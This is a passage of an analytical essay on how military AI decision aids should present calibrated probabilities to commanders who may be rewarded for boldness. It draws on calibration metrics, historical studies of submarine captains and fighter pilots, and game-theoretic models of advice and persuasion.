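# How AI decision aids should convey uncertainty to commanders who are rewarded for boldness

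## Calibrated advice and the two ways to misuse it

Military decision aids are computer systems that give commanders assessments, forecasts or recommendations but leave the decision to them. Current aids use artificial intelligence to search more data than a staff could read, and some attach a probability or confidence rating to their output. A commander can misuse such a rating in two ways, by following advice that deserved doubt or by dismissing sound advice. Misuse is a bigger problem where a service praises and promotes officers for acting quickly on incomplete information, because those officers have a reason to favour action before they read the advice.

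Suppose a warship's sensors pick up an unidentified vessel (a "contact", in naval speech), and the decision aid shows the captain a message, or advisory, that reads "hostile, probability 0.7". This ship either is hostile or isn't, so the probability describes a whole class of cases. Among all the contacts to which the aid gives 0.7, about seven in ten should prove hostile. The aid is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies in this way at every value.

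If an aid assigns each contact a 0.7 probability of being a threat, about three in ten should turn out to be harmless. One harmless contact therefore does not show that the 0.7 was wrong. Checking whether the aid is calibrated requires a long record of its estimates and their outcomes.

### Checking the number against the record

To build that record, someone has to collect past advisories, find out what each contact really was, and sort the advisories into groups by stated probability. The groups can be coarse. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, a mathematician's primer on scoring forecasts, puts every event that seems 60% to 80% likely into one group and forecasts 70% for all of them. Here is an invented record of 1,000 advisories:

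| Stated probability of "hostile" | Advisories | Proved hostile | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 90% |

Every row matches, so this aid is calibrated. Real records are messier, and small groups can mislead. If the aid had given 0.7 only ten times, luck alone would produce five or fewer hostile contacts about 15% of the time, and an inspector might report a fault that isn't there. With 300 advisories, luck seldom moves the share outside 65% to 75%. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns of the same problem in the reliability diagram, the usual graph of such a table, where finer groups contain fewer cases and can distort the picture.

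A navy would also need to know the truth about every contact to fill in the table, but a vessel that sailed away or sank may never get a reliable label. If the captain's choices determine which contacts anyone identifies afterwards, the record covers a skewed sample.

Calibration is also not enough to make an aid useful. In the invented record, 400 of the 1,000 contacts were hostile, a base rate of 40%. A painted sign that read "hostile, probability 0.4" for every contact would be perfectly calibrated on that record, but it would be useless because it would give a fishing boat and a missile boat the same number. Similarly, *Metacognition about the past and future* points out that people who predict their own performance by giving their average success rate on every trial may be well calibrated without any insight into individual trials.

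The sign lacks discrimination, the ability to tell true cases from false. Suppose the captain treats every contact with a stated probability above 0.5 as hostile. The right cut-off, called the decision threshold, depends on what the captain stands to gain and lose. With the aid, the captain picks out 400 contacts, 300 of them hostile, but with the sign, the captain picks out none and misses all 400 hostile contacts.

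One score captures both properties. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with a hostile contact counting as 1 and a harmless one as 0, so that lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = variance of outcomes − discrimination + calibration error

The variance is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and no aid can change it. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's hostile share and the base rate, averaged over all advisories: 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.09. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its hostile share, averaged the same way, and is zero here. The aid scores 0.24 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.15, and the sign scores 0.24.

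Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, ran this check on 1,514 real forecasts that one intelligence unit's analysts made between 2005 and 2011, sorted into nine probability groups. The outcomes happened to have the same variance as the invented ones, 0.24, and the analysts' discrimination was 0.182, twice that of the invented aid. If any probability above 0.5 counts as a yes, 94% of the forecasts were right. Calibration error was small, at 0.016, and came mostly from analysts giving probabilities that were too close to 0.5. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome and were left out of the main count. When Mandel and Barnes included them with partial marks, the Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still good.

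They also tried correcting the forecasts by changing each 0.75 to 0.9 and each 0.9 to 1, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale. This cut the typical gap between stated and observed frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones. Still, miscalibration can be easy to fix, because anyone with a good record of past forecasts and outcomes can relabel the groups. Relabeling can't fix poor discrimination, because contacts that the aid puts in the same group would still share a label.

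The better a calibrated aid is at telling cases apart, the closer its probabilities get to 0% or 100%. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the example of medical images, where a system that is right more than 90% of the time must give near-certain answers on most images, and a perfect one would give only 0% or 100%. If a calibrated aid keeps showing a captain 70%, it can't separate those contacts any further.

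In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, practised with the output of a 94%-accurate network, and then worked alone. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, and the calibration error of that group's own judgments fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. The group that saw properly calibrated, more extreme probabilities did not improve. Because this result concerns what novices learn from practice, it might be a reason for reconsidering what officers see in a training simulator, but not for understating an aid's confidence to a captain at sea.

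### Three kinds of doubt behind one number

Two advisories can both read 0.7 and deserve quite different treatment, because an advisory can carry at least three kinds of uncertainty.

The probability on the screen is the probability that the claim is true, and no sensor could remove all the uncertainty it expresses. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a fair coin. Enough tosses will establish that the probability of heads is 0.5, but the next toss remains as uncertain as ever. Similarly, a closer look might settle whether the contact is hostile now, but whether it will turn and attack within the hour depends partly on a decision its captain may not have made yet.

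The quality and age of the data also matter. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) separates the probability that a judgment is true from an analyst's confidence in its basis, and treats the reliability of the available evidence as one of three dimensions of that confidence. Suppose an aid gives a probability of 0.7 for each of two contacts. The first rests on current radar, radio emissions and camera data, and the second on a single sighting from forty minutes ago, in which time a vessel at 25 knots covers almost 17 nautical miles. Another look at the first contact would change little, but sending a helicopter to the second might move the number to 0.9 (three times in four) or to 0.1 (one time in four). Those average out to 0.7, so a captain who must decide immediately should treat the two contacts alike, while one who has ten minutes should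 treat them differently. War makes this kind of doubt worse because, as Probasco and colleagues note, units with poor communications report patchily, a single sensor can flood the data stream, and enemies hide and deceive.

The third doubt is whether the case resembles those on which the aid was tested. It is the easiest to overlook, because the screen may look no different. In the invented record, the aid gave a 0.7 to 210 of the 400 hostile contacts (52.5%) and 90 of the 600 harmless ones (15%), so 70% of the contacts rated 0.7 were hostile. If the ship then enters a strait full of fishing boats, where only one contact in twenty is hostile, the same rates produce a different result. Among 4,000 contacts, the aid will give a 0.7 to 105 of the 200 hostile ones and 570 of the 3,800 harmless ones. Only 105 of those 675, or about 16%, are hostile, even though the sensors and the aid's reading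 of each vessel are as good as before.

*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* compared six image classifiers, first on development data and then on images from elsewhere. The model that was best calibrated in development was the second worst calibrated on the outside images, where its calibration error roughly doubled, from 0.019 to 0.040. Those errors are still small, and classifying cattle disease is very different from identifying warships, but the result shows that a good calibration score in testing may not hold in other settings.

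*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the classic military case, in which someone uses a classifier trained on images from winter or from Europe to find tanks in a desert. The report calls classifiers' own confidence estimates "often dubious", because a classifier can attach high confidence to a wrong answer, and says operators generally lack tools to warn them when an output is more likely than usual to be wrong. Wording might help a little. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of the cases where certain indicators appeared. A captain who reads "210 of 300 similar contacts in open water were hostile" can at least notice when the ship isn't in open water and the figure may not apply.

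### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

For a single contact, call the advice right if the contact turns out to be what the aid rated more likely. Crossing that with the captain's response gives four cases:

| | Captain follows | Captain rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Sound reliance | Discounting |
| **Advice wrong** | Over-deference, if there was reason to doubt | Sound override |

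Discounting also covers the captain who reads 0.9 and acts as though it were 0.6. The condition attached to over-deference matters because much research leaves it out and counts every acceptance of wrong advice as an error. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that this grades people by luck. If a person is right 60% of the time and a machine 99.999% of the time, following the machine is correct even when it turns out to be wrong. The paper favors grading people on whether they deferred when the machine could be expected to do better.

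Suppose the captain and the aid disagree about 100 contacts, and the aid is right on 70. On 60 of the contacts the data are fresh, and the aid is right 54 times. On the other 40 the data are old, and it is right only 16 times. If the captain knows this, the best policy is to follow the aid on the 60 and overrule it on the 40, which gives 54 + 24 = 78 correct calls. A captain who does this still follows wrong advice 6 times and rejects right advice 16 times. A table that counts only outcomes would show 22 errors, even though the captain made the best choice each time given the information available.

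A second captain follows the aid on every contact and gets 70 right. A third follows it on 60, the ideal number, but picks them without checking the age of the data and gets only 42 + 12 = 54. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, name these failures separately. The second captain has a reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often when captain and aid disagree. The third follows it the right number of times but has a discrimination loss, which comes from not telling its good advice from its bad. Someone who misjudges the aid's overall accuracy may only need to see its test results. The third captain needs a display that makes the age of the data hard to miss, or a stronger reason to check it.

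The third captain's score also shows the danger of scepticism for its own sake. When an aid is right more often than not, rejecting its advice at random causes more errors than it prevents. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right on 75% of trials, an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Changing how the advice was presented mostly changed how often people agreed with the AI, with little sign that they got better at spotting its mistakes.

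People may over-defer to advice because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for themselves. They may discount it because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust advice because it comes from a machine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists other causes, such as confidence in one's ability to decide without help. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so it is an assumption that these causes also apply to trained officers. The review also stresses the opinion a person held before seeing the advice. A captain who had already decided that a contact was hostile before reading "hostile, 0.7" has not deferred to the aid.

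A bold captain who wants to act may accept "hostile, 0.7" without a check, then dismiss "hostile, 0.3" an hour later. An observer would log the first response as automation bias and the second as algorithm aversion. Both labels would be wrong, because the captain was responding to whether the advice favoured action, not to the fact that it came from a machine.

### What the aids do and who reads them

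The ship's captain is a simple case, with one aid, one claim and one reader. Current systems do much more. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe aids that collect sensor reports, imagery, intelligence and supply data in a common store and draw from it what each user needs. The best known in the United States is the Maven Smart System, which supports targeting. With such aids, an air defender sees possible airborne threats and the units available to intercept them. An army corps's fires officer, who directs artillery and missiles, sees likely threats in order of priority and the units best placed to engage them. A logistics planner sees which units are likely to run short of ammunition, and a senior commander sees unusual enemy behaviour and suggestions for deterring it. Other aids draft courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled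 Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) examines an experimental aid of this kind, COA-GPT.

Few of these outputs go straight to the person who decides. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate the usual route with a hypothetical strike. Intelligence analysts get a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, and the aid offers a plan with a larger blast radius. Only then do an officer, the authorizing commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk that the target escapes against the risk to civilians.

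The confidence level appears only in the first step of that story. By the time the commander is choosing, people are discussing munitions and blast radius and taking the target's identity for granted. Suppose the analysts' screen showed a 0.7 probability that the target is what it seems to be, and the planners' screen shows a 0.8 probability that the strike will succeed if it is. The chance of hitting the right target is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, a number the commander needs but no one in this chain is responsible for calculating.

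## Whether armed forces reward boldness

A commander who learns that a strike has a 0.56 chance of hitting the right target may still have a reason to order it if the service treats officers who strike and miss better than officers who wait. Military manuals often describe a policy like this. Records of how officers were actually treated are less consistent, and in peacetime officers have often faced pressure to be cautious.

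### What the manuals ask for

Staff colleges still teach *On War* (1832), in which the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz devotes a chapter to boldness. He thinks boldness gives a commander an advantage that calculations of time, distance and numbers don't capture, because a bold commander profits from the enemy's hesitation. If two commanders are equally intelligent, he expects the timid one to do far more damage to their cause than the bold one. He even welcomes misplaced boldness in the ranks as a sign of a healthy army.

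In the same chapter, Clausewitz writes that the higher a commander's rank, the more reflection must guide his boldness. He holds that boldness usually beats timidity but has no such advantage over deliberate caution, which comes from judgment rather than fear. He also observes that boldness becomes rarer as officers rise, and that many generals known for indecision had been daring when young. If he was right, promotion in the armies he knew did little to preserve boldness among senior officers.

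The German army's manual *Truppenführung* ("Command of Troops", 1933) turned the preference for boldness into a rule about blame. Everyone from the highest commander to the youngest soldier was to know that omission and neglect would count more heavily against them than a mistake in the choice of means. The rule is narrow because it only compares doing nothing with pursuing the right task by a poor method. A captain who fires on a harmless ship has made a mistake about the target, so on a strict reading the rule does not protect that captain.

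*Warfighting* (MCDP 1, 1997), the US Marine Corps' basic statement of doctrine, goes further. It says leaders should treat junior officers' errors of overboldness leniently, as a necessary part of learning, and deal severely with errors of inaction or timidity. Suppose two lieutenants have the same poor information. One attacks a farm that turns out to be empty, and the other waits while the enemy escapes. Under this policy the first gets advice and the second gets a reprimand, even though they judged the odds equally well. The policy rewards boldness by protecting bold officers from blame. However, the leniency is only for junior leaders and doesn't extend to recklessness, and the manual also warns against staking the whole chance of success on one improbable event.

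The US Army's doctrine gives the least support to the premise that armed forces reward boldness. Under what it calls mission command, a superior states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to work out the method. The 2012 manual, ADP 6-0, made accepting "prudent risk" one of six principles and defined it as deliberate exposure to injury or loss when the commander judges the outcome worth it. A commander who followed this exactly would act when the expected gain exceeded the expected loss and hold back when it didn't, and a calibrated probability is useful for making that comparison. But superiors usually review the commander's judgment after they know the outcome.

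Military manuals describe what a service wants its officers to believe about praise and blame. Checking whether the service acts accordingly requires looking at which officers kept their jobs.

### Submarine captains who came home without a sinking

The usual example is the American submarine force in the Pacific in 1942. In the popular version, the navy entered the war with timid peacetime captains, removed about a third of them, and started winning once aggressive ones took over. The story goes back to Clay Blair's history *Silent Victory* (1975), which says that the submarine commands relieved about 40 of 135 captains in 1942, mostly for not producing results.

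Junge, in *The First Skipper Problem*, checked this against patrol data and lists of commanding officers, and could confirm only 29 removals among 131 captains, or 22%. Ten of the 29 had physical or mental health problems, three had reportedly planned badly or been unlucky, and nobody recorded why two others were removed. That leaves 14 captains removed for poor patrols, about one in nine of the 131.

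Superiors also tolerated many patrols without attacks. American submarines made almost 200 patrols in the first year of the war, and 76 produced no attack. Even if all 14 removals followed such patrols, at least 62 of the 76 did not lead to the captain's removal. In the Atlantic, where only 5 of 114 patrols sank anything, Junge found no documented case of a captain removed for an unproductive patrol. Perhaps superiors there understood that a captain can't attack ships that aren't present.

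Removal seldom ended a career, either. Of the 14 captains, five commanded submarines again during the war, and four received the Navy Cross, the second-highest American award for valour, for the patrols that had supposedly disgraced them. Donald McGregor lost command of USS Gar after two patrols without an attack. The navy then promoted him and gave him another submarine, USS Seahorse. *Confidence in our team* (Holwitt, 2019) reports that he turned down aggressive suggestions there before his superiors decided to replace him. He later commanded a transport ship and retired as a rear admiral. Over the whole war, the navy removed about 60 of more than 700 submarine captains, and 25 of those removed later held another command. Only two left the service, both with severe mental illness.

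The penalty was real but mild, and it is hard to say what it punished, because "unproductive" could mean that a captain didn't attack or that he attacked and missed. Two cases suggest that attacking counted for something by itself. John McKnight sank two ships in his last two patrols in USS Porpoise, but he had found 23 good targets, and the admiral in charge, Charles Lockwood, regretted that McKnight had not attacked more of them. Dudley Morton, the most celebrated captain of the campaign, once came back from six attacks without sinking a ship and kept his command. These two cases are weak evidence, though, partly because Morton already had a reputation to protect him.

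Before the war, the same navy had taught its captains the opposite lesson. Fleet exercises had convinced it that aircraft would easily find submarines, so it put staying hidden first. According to CIMSEC, an American forum on maritime security, the commander of the Asiatic squadron threatened to relieve captains whose periscopes gave them away. A captain who trained under that threat and let a convoy pass in December 1941 was arguably doing what the navy had rewarded. Junge, himself a navy captain, interprets most of the early failures this way.

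It is also unclear how much boldness contributed to the later success. In 1942 only three patrols made ten or more attacks, and their 35 attacks sank 13 ships. In 1944 there were 11 such patrols, and their 120 attacks sank 65 ships. Ships sunk per attack rose from 0.37 to 0.54, and a lack of boldness can't explain the lower figure because all these captains attacked often. Intelligence about Japanese shipping got much better after 1942, and the early torpedoes were faulty, so any admiral who judged captains by tonnage in 1942 was partly measuring the quality of their torpedoes.

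In *Quantitative Archival Analysis in Strategic Studies*, Biddle, Min and Samotin (2023) turned the campaign's narrative records into data, using text-recognition software and paid or volunteer helpers to code qualities such as initiative and leadership. Their first results are tentative, but these two qualities may have mattered less in submarine combat than the intellectual and personal qualities behind a strong record at the Naval Academy. If this holds up, a navy that picked captains for daring would have been using the wrong criterion.

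### Fighter pilots and a former comrade's honour

Removals show what a service punishes, but there is a much better study of the effect of praise. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) uses monthly records for 5,081 German daytime fighter pilots in the Second World War who had each claimed at least one enemy aircraft. It examines what happened when the armed forces' daily bulletin, which went out by radio and in the press, praised a pilot by name. Fewer than 1,200 of the 18 million men who served received this honour, including 60 fighter pilots, most of whom earned it by the number of aircraft they had shot down.

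Ager and colleagues studied pilots who had once flown in the same squadron as an honoured pilot and had since moved to another, so they no longer shared his weather, orders or enemies. Comparing honoured pilots with the rest would have shown little, because the honoured ones were exceptional to begin with. Walter Schuck, for example, had not flown with Franz Doerr for 20 months when the bulletin named Doerr in June 1944. Schuck shot down 30 aircraft that month, after shooting down 8, 11 and 10 in the previous three months.

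Schuck was an extreme case, but the averages changed in the same direction. These pilots scored 0.7 victories and died at a rate of 2.7% in a normal month, compared with 1.4 victories and 4.1% in a month when the bulletin named a former comrade. Some of that gap arose because busy months brought both more fighting and more to praise. After adjusting for the month, squadron, front, aircraft type and each pilot's skill, Ager and colleagues still found 0.38 extra victories and a 75% higher risk of leaving the records, which nearly always meant death or a disabling wound.

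To check whether the former comrades were reacting to the bulletin or just to the feat, the researchers took 72 of the mentions and matched each with up to five pilots whose records made them plausible candidates but whom the bulletin never named. The unnamed pilots had done slightly better that month, with 10.4 victories against 8.0. Yet in a window of six months on either side of the mention, the risk of loss among the named pilots' former comrades rose to 2.9 times what the comparison predicted, and these comrades scored 0.31 more victories a month. This isn't a randomised experiment, but it's hard to think of a hidden cause that would affect the scattered former squadron-mates of one ace but not those of another with a similar record. The effects also held among pilots based hundreds of miles from the man the bulletin had named.

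Skill changed the bargain:

| Pilots, by earlier record | Usual victories per month | Extra victories after a comrade's honour | Risk of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 times (not statistically significant) |
| Other 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 times |

Both groups raised their scores by a little under 50%. But the ordinary pilots gained only about one extra victory every four months, and their risk of being killed was much higher. The estimate for the top pilots is too noisy to conclude that they took on no extra danger.

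Part of the rise came from flying more. Flight logs survive for only a few of these men, but among 14 pilots with a named comrade, combat flights rose from under 60% of all flights to about 70%. The rest of the rise seems to have come from taking greater risks in combat. Losses per day with a victory rose by more than five percentage points, which extra flying alone would not explain. A pilot could have attacked from a poor position, stayed for a second kill when exhausted, or pressed on in a damaged aircraft. The records don't show those choices, so the greater risk-taking is an inference.

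The motive seems personal, because pilots reacted far more to a former comrade's honour than to a stranger's, even though a stranger's honour changed their standing in the air force just as much. In one anecdote from the study, Werner Mölders agreed to spend three days in meetings in Berlin only if his rival Adolf Galland was grounded for the same three days. Hermann Göring, who ran the air force, accepted.

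The air force honoured pilots only for confirmed victories. It wanted a witness to every kill and often sent someone to look for the wreck. One ace, Heinz Knoke, got credit for 33 victories and none for another 19 that he claimed. The pilots still took greater risks, because they could only get a confirmed victory by entering a fight that might go badly. A service can therefore get more risk-taking than it wants even when it rewards only success.

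It is unknown whether the German air force gained or lost by this, because the answer depends on the cost and quality of replacement pilots, which Ager and colleagues could not determine. The findings also may not apply to a ship's captain or a corps commander. A pilot in a dogfight risks his own life and decides alone in seconds, while a commander mostly risks other people's lives and has a staff, which could make a commander either more or less careful.

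### Reasons to hold back

*Warfighting* says that there must be no "zero defects" mentality, meaning a career system in which one mistake ends a career, presumably because officers had been complaining about it. In a recent example from the navy, Junge noted at the time that after two collisions killed 17 sailors in 2017, people at five levels of the Pacific Fleet's chain of command lost their posts or learned that their careers were over, all within about three months.

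In the Second World War, by contrast, at least five captains he lists ran their submarines aground, and all of them held a command afterwards. Two of the boats were total losses, and the navy removed two of the five captains from command. In war the navy needed experienced captains and forgave a great deal to keep them. In peacetime an accident goes on the record, while an opportunity let pass in an exercise leaves hardly a trace, so an ambitious officer has good reason to be careful.

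Fear of casualties can have the same effect in a real war, especially one fought for limited stakes. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, commanders at first kept their aircraft above 15,000 feet, out of reach of most Serbian air defences, and accepted that pilots would see less of what they were bombing. Legal and political review also discourages boldness, because it makes striking more work than holding back. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a planned air strike that the military expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the defence secretary's approval. But review may also make an officer more willing to strike, because the lawyer and superior who signed off would share the blame if the strike went wrong.

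Scholars of international relations have mostly thought of officers as cautious. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* describes and challenges the standard account, in which soldiers have seen combat and so advise against force unless conditions are very good. It suggests that the caution may come from civilian control. Officers may have strong incentives to favour force, but hold back where a civilian government can punish them for a failed military venture. If so, their caution depends on who imposes the penalties, and would disappear if those penalties changed.

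Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver studied American disputes from 1816 to 1992 in *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?* (2002). According to a summary by the political science publisher PoliSciData, a higher share of military veterans in government was associated with fewer conflicts started but greater escalation once a conflict had begun. The veterans in the study were politicians, and a correlation over 176 years has many possible causes. Still, the difference matters here because most of the evidence for military caution concerns whether to start a war, and a captain with an unidentified contact on the screen is past that decision.

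Direct comparisons of officers with civilians are scarce. Zwald and Berejikian surveyed 470 serving US officers and a sample of the public for *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?*, and presented their work as the first empirical evaluation of a gap that scholars had assumed since the 1950s. Their survey covered beliefs about foreign policy, which are only indirect evidence of how an officer would decide whether to fire.

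I would not average all this into a verdict that armed forces are moderately bold.

Commanders face the clearest pressure to act in a long war that has produced few results, and to be cautious in peacetime or in a small war that the public is watching closely.

### Acting, winning and appearing certain

"Boldness" also covers three different things that a service might reward: acting, winning and appearing certain. Suppose a captain reads "hostile, probability 0.7" and opens fire. A service that rewards acting gives the captain credit immediately, whatever the contact turns out to be. A service that rewards winning can't give credit until someone identifies the wreck. A service that rewards appearing certain gives credit for how sure the captain sounded when giving the order, and would give as much to a captain who sounded equally sure in deciding not to fire.

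| Evidence | What brought credit or blame | Kind of reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Truppenführung*, *Warfighting* | More blame for inaction than for a mistaken action | Acting |
| ADP 6-0 | Taking risks that are worth the cost | None of the three |
| Submarine removals (Junge) | Few attacks, few sinkings, or both | Acting and winning, mixed together |
| Pre-war submarine exercises (CIMSEC) | Blame for being seen | The reverse of acting |
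| German fighter pilots (Ager and colleagues) | Confirmed victories | Winning |

Clausewitz doesn't fit in the table because he argues that boldness tends to succeed and says little about how armies should reward it. The work on veterans and officers' attitudes doesn't fit either, because it covers what people believed or chose, not whether they were rewarded for it.

The evidence that armed forces reward acting therefore consists mostly of promises in manuals, though a few submarine cases hint at such a reward. People often cite the US Navy's treatment of the captain of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a later case. The best data concern rewards for winning, which are only as reliable as the checks on who won. The German air force checked by sending people to look for wrecks. In Colombia in the 2000s, soldiers under pressure to produce enemy dead murdered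 thousands of civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat.

Of the three, the evidence is thinnest on whether armed forces reward appearing certain, although this may matter most for an aid that reports doubt. The US Army's leadership manual, ADP 6-22 (2019), lists confidence among the attributes of a leader and describes it partly as projecting certainty that the unit can accomplish its mission. A commander could project that certainty about the unit while telling the staff there is a 70% chance that the target has been identified correctly. Neither the submarine records nor the pilots' show whether officers who do so are promoted as often as those who leave out the probability. The nearest example is Joseph Callaghan, who wrote in his patrol report that exhaustion had led him to fire a shot he would otherwise have held. He lost command of USS Porpoise as soon as the patrol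 ended, but the exhaustion he admitted to was reason enough to relieve him.

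## Theory: how a reward for boldness changes the response to stated odds

A lenient manual or a colleague's medal matters to the design of a decision aid only if it changes how a commander acts on a given probability. The size of that change depends on how large the reward is relative to the stakes, as an example with invented numbers can show.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a commander can attack or hold back. A successful attack is worth 40 points to the force, a failed one costs 60, and holding back is worth nothing either way. If p is the probability of success, an attack is worth on average

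40p − 60(1 − p) = 100p − 60

to the force. This is positive when p is above 0.60, so 0.60 is the force's decision threshold.

If the commander also gets a boldness reward of 20 for attacking, whatever the result, the commander's own sum becomes 100p − 40, and the threshold falls to 0.40. In general, a reward of B lowers the threshold to (60 − B)/100. A reprimand worth 20 for holding back would have the same effect, because the threshold depends only on the difference in payoff between the two choices.

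Suppose also that p takes every value from 0 to 1 equally often. The commander then attacks against the force's interest whenever p is between 0.40 and 0.60, which is a fifth of all cases. The force loses an average of 10 points by attacking in those cases. The aid is already perfectly calibrated and the commander believes every number, so better calibration or more trust would not change these decisions.

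| Commander | Average value to the force without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| No boldness reward | 0 | 8 |
| Boldness reward of 20 | −10 | 6 |

Without the aid, both commanders know only that attacks succeed half the time, so the unrewarded one always holds back and the rewarded one always attacks. The reward therefore wastes a quarter of what the aid could achieve, but the aid still adds 16 points for the rewarded commander, compared with 8 for the unrewarded one.

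The service might never notice the waste. Over 100 decisions with the aid, the unrewarded commander attacks 40 times, winning 32 and failing in 8, while the commander rewarded for boldness attacks 60 times, winning 42 and failing in 18. A promotion board that counted victories would prefer the rewarded commander, even though the 10 extra failures do more harm than the 10 extra wins do good.

A reward for winning lowers the threshold less than an equal reward for acting. If the commander gets the 20 points only after a success, the threshold falls to 60/120, or 0.50. The bonus for success would have to be 50 points to lower it to 0.40.

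### Shading the number

A designer could try to cancel the reward by understating every probability. Suppose the aid secretly subtracts 0.20 from each one. A commander whose threshold is 0.40 then attacks only when the true probability is above 0.60, as the force would wish, and the force gets its full 8 points. When the true probability is 0.55, for example, the screen shows 0.35 and the commander holds back.

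Subtracting 0.20 from the displayed chance of success works only while the commander doesn't know about it. The numbers displayed before an attack now average 0.60, but 80% of the attacks succeed. After 20 attacks, about 16 would have succeeded when the displayed numbers implied 12, and anyone who kept a record could work out the correction. A commander who adds the 0.20 back will again attack when the true chance of success is as low as 0.40. The designer could then subtract 0.40, but that would work only until the commander discovered it too.

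Going back to honest numbers might make things worse. If the commander keeps adding 0.20 to numbers that are no longer understated, attacks begin at a true probability of 0.20, and the aid's value to the force falls to zero. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes a similar problem. In its model, senders face some penalty for misstating what they know, but they want the receiver to think more highly of them than the facts justify. They exaggerate, and the receiver discounts their claims enough that he is not misled on average. Senders keep exaggerating because one who told the plain truth would seem worse than he is.

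Once both sides understand the shading, an adviser can still convey roughly what the odds are. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what economists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender can send without direct penalty and the receiver can't verify. An informed sender reports to a receiver who makes the decision and wants something slightly different. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the true value lies in. The ranges are more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

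MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) sets out a standard version in which each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it prefers. Suppose a commander is choosing what share of a squadron to send. The share the commander would prefer with full information is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the adviser would always send 0.10 less. The equations then imply that the adviser can credibly convey at most two messages, "below 0.70" and "above 0.70". If the two preferred shares differed by only 0.05, three messages would be possible.

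### A line instead of a number

For the attack decision, the designer can replace the number with two messages, "above 0.60" and "below 0.60". "Below 0.60" covers everything from 0 to 0.60 and so implies an average of 0.30. That is under the bold commander's threshold of 0.40, so the commander holds back. "Above 0.60" implies an average of 0.80, and the commander attacks. The force gets its 8 points even if the commander knows exactly how the aid works and why.

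The method works because it groups cases at 0.50, where the commander would attack, with cases at 0.10, where the commander wouldn't. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this kind of grouping in general. Its example is a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so an investigation that revealed everything would bring 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead designs one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

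The prosecutor must fix the method in advance and report the result honestly. Software can bind a designer in the same way, which matters when the boldness reward grows. Once the reward exceeds 30, the commander's threshold drops below 0.30, and the message "below 0.60" no longer deters an attack. With a reward of 35, the commander attacks whatever the screen shows, and the force loses 10 points per decision. Plain numbers would have left it about 1.9 points ahead. As the reward grows, plain numbers become less useful gradually, while the two-message aid fails abruptly.

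The designer could make the method work again by moving the line to 0.50. "Below 0.50" implies a probability of 0.25, which equals the new threshold, and the force gets 7.5 of its 8 points. But the aid must show "above 0.50" for a case at 0.55, where the force would prefer the commander to hold back. A human adviser would be tempted to misreport that case, and a commander who expected this would stop following the advice. The designer also has to know the size of the reward to place the line correctly.

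Two messages can also correct caution. If attacking carries a private penalty of 20, perhaps because a failure would end a career, the commander's threshold is 0.80. "Above 0.60" implies a probability of exactly 0.80, just enough to make attacking acceptable. With shading, the same commander would never attack, because an aid that subtracts 0.20 never shows more than 0.80. The pressure on officers changes between war and peace, so a method that can work even when its designer misjudges whether that pressure favors boldness or caution has an advantage.

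Whether the method works depends on the mix of cases, though. If p were spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.90, "below 0.60" would imply an average of 0.45, and the bold commander would attack. The method also requires the commander to average over the possible values of p. One who reads "below 0.60" as "a little under 0.60" will attack every time. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) finds a related weakness in a model where an algorithm chooses which facts to show a busy person. The choices that are best for a sophisticated user aren't robust when the user is partly naive, and they are often infeasible to compute.

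#### What the commander loses

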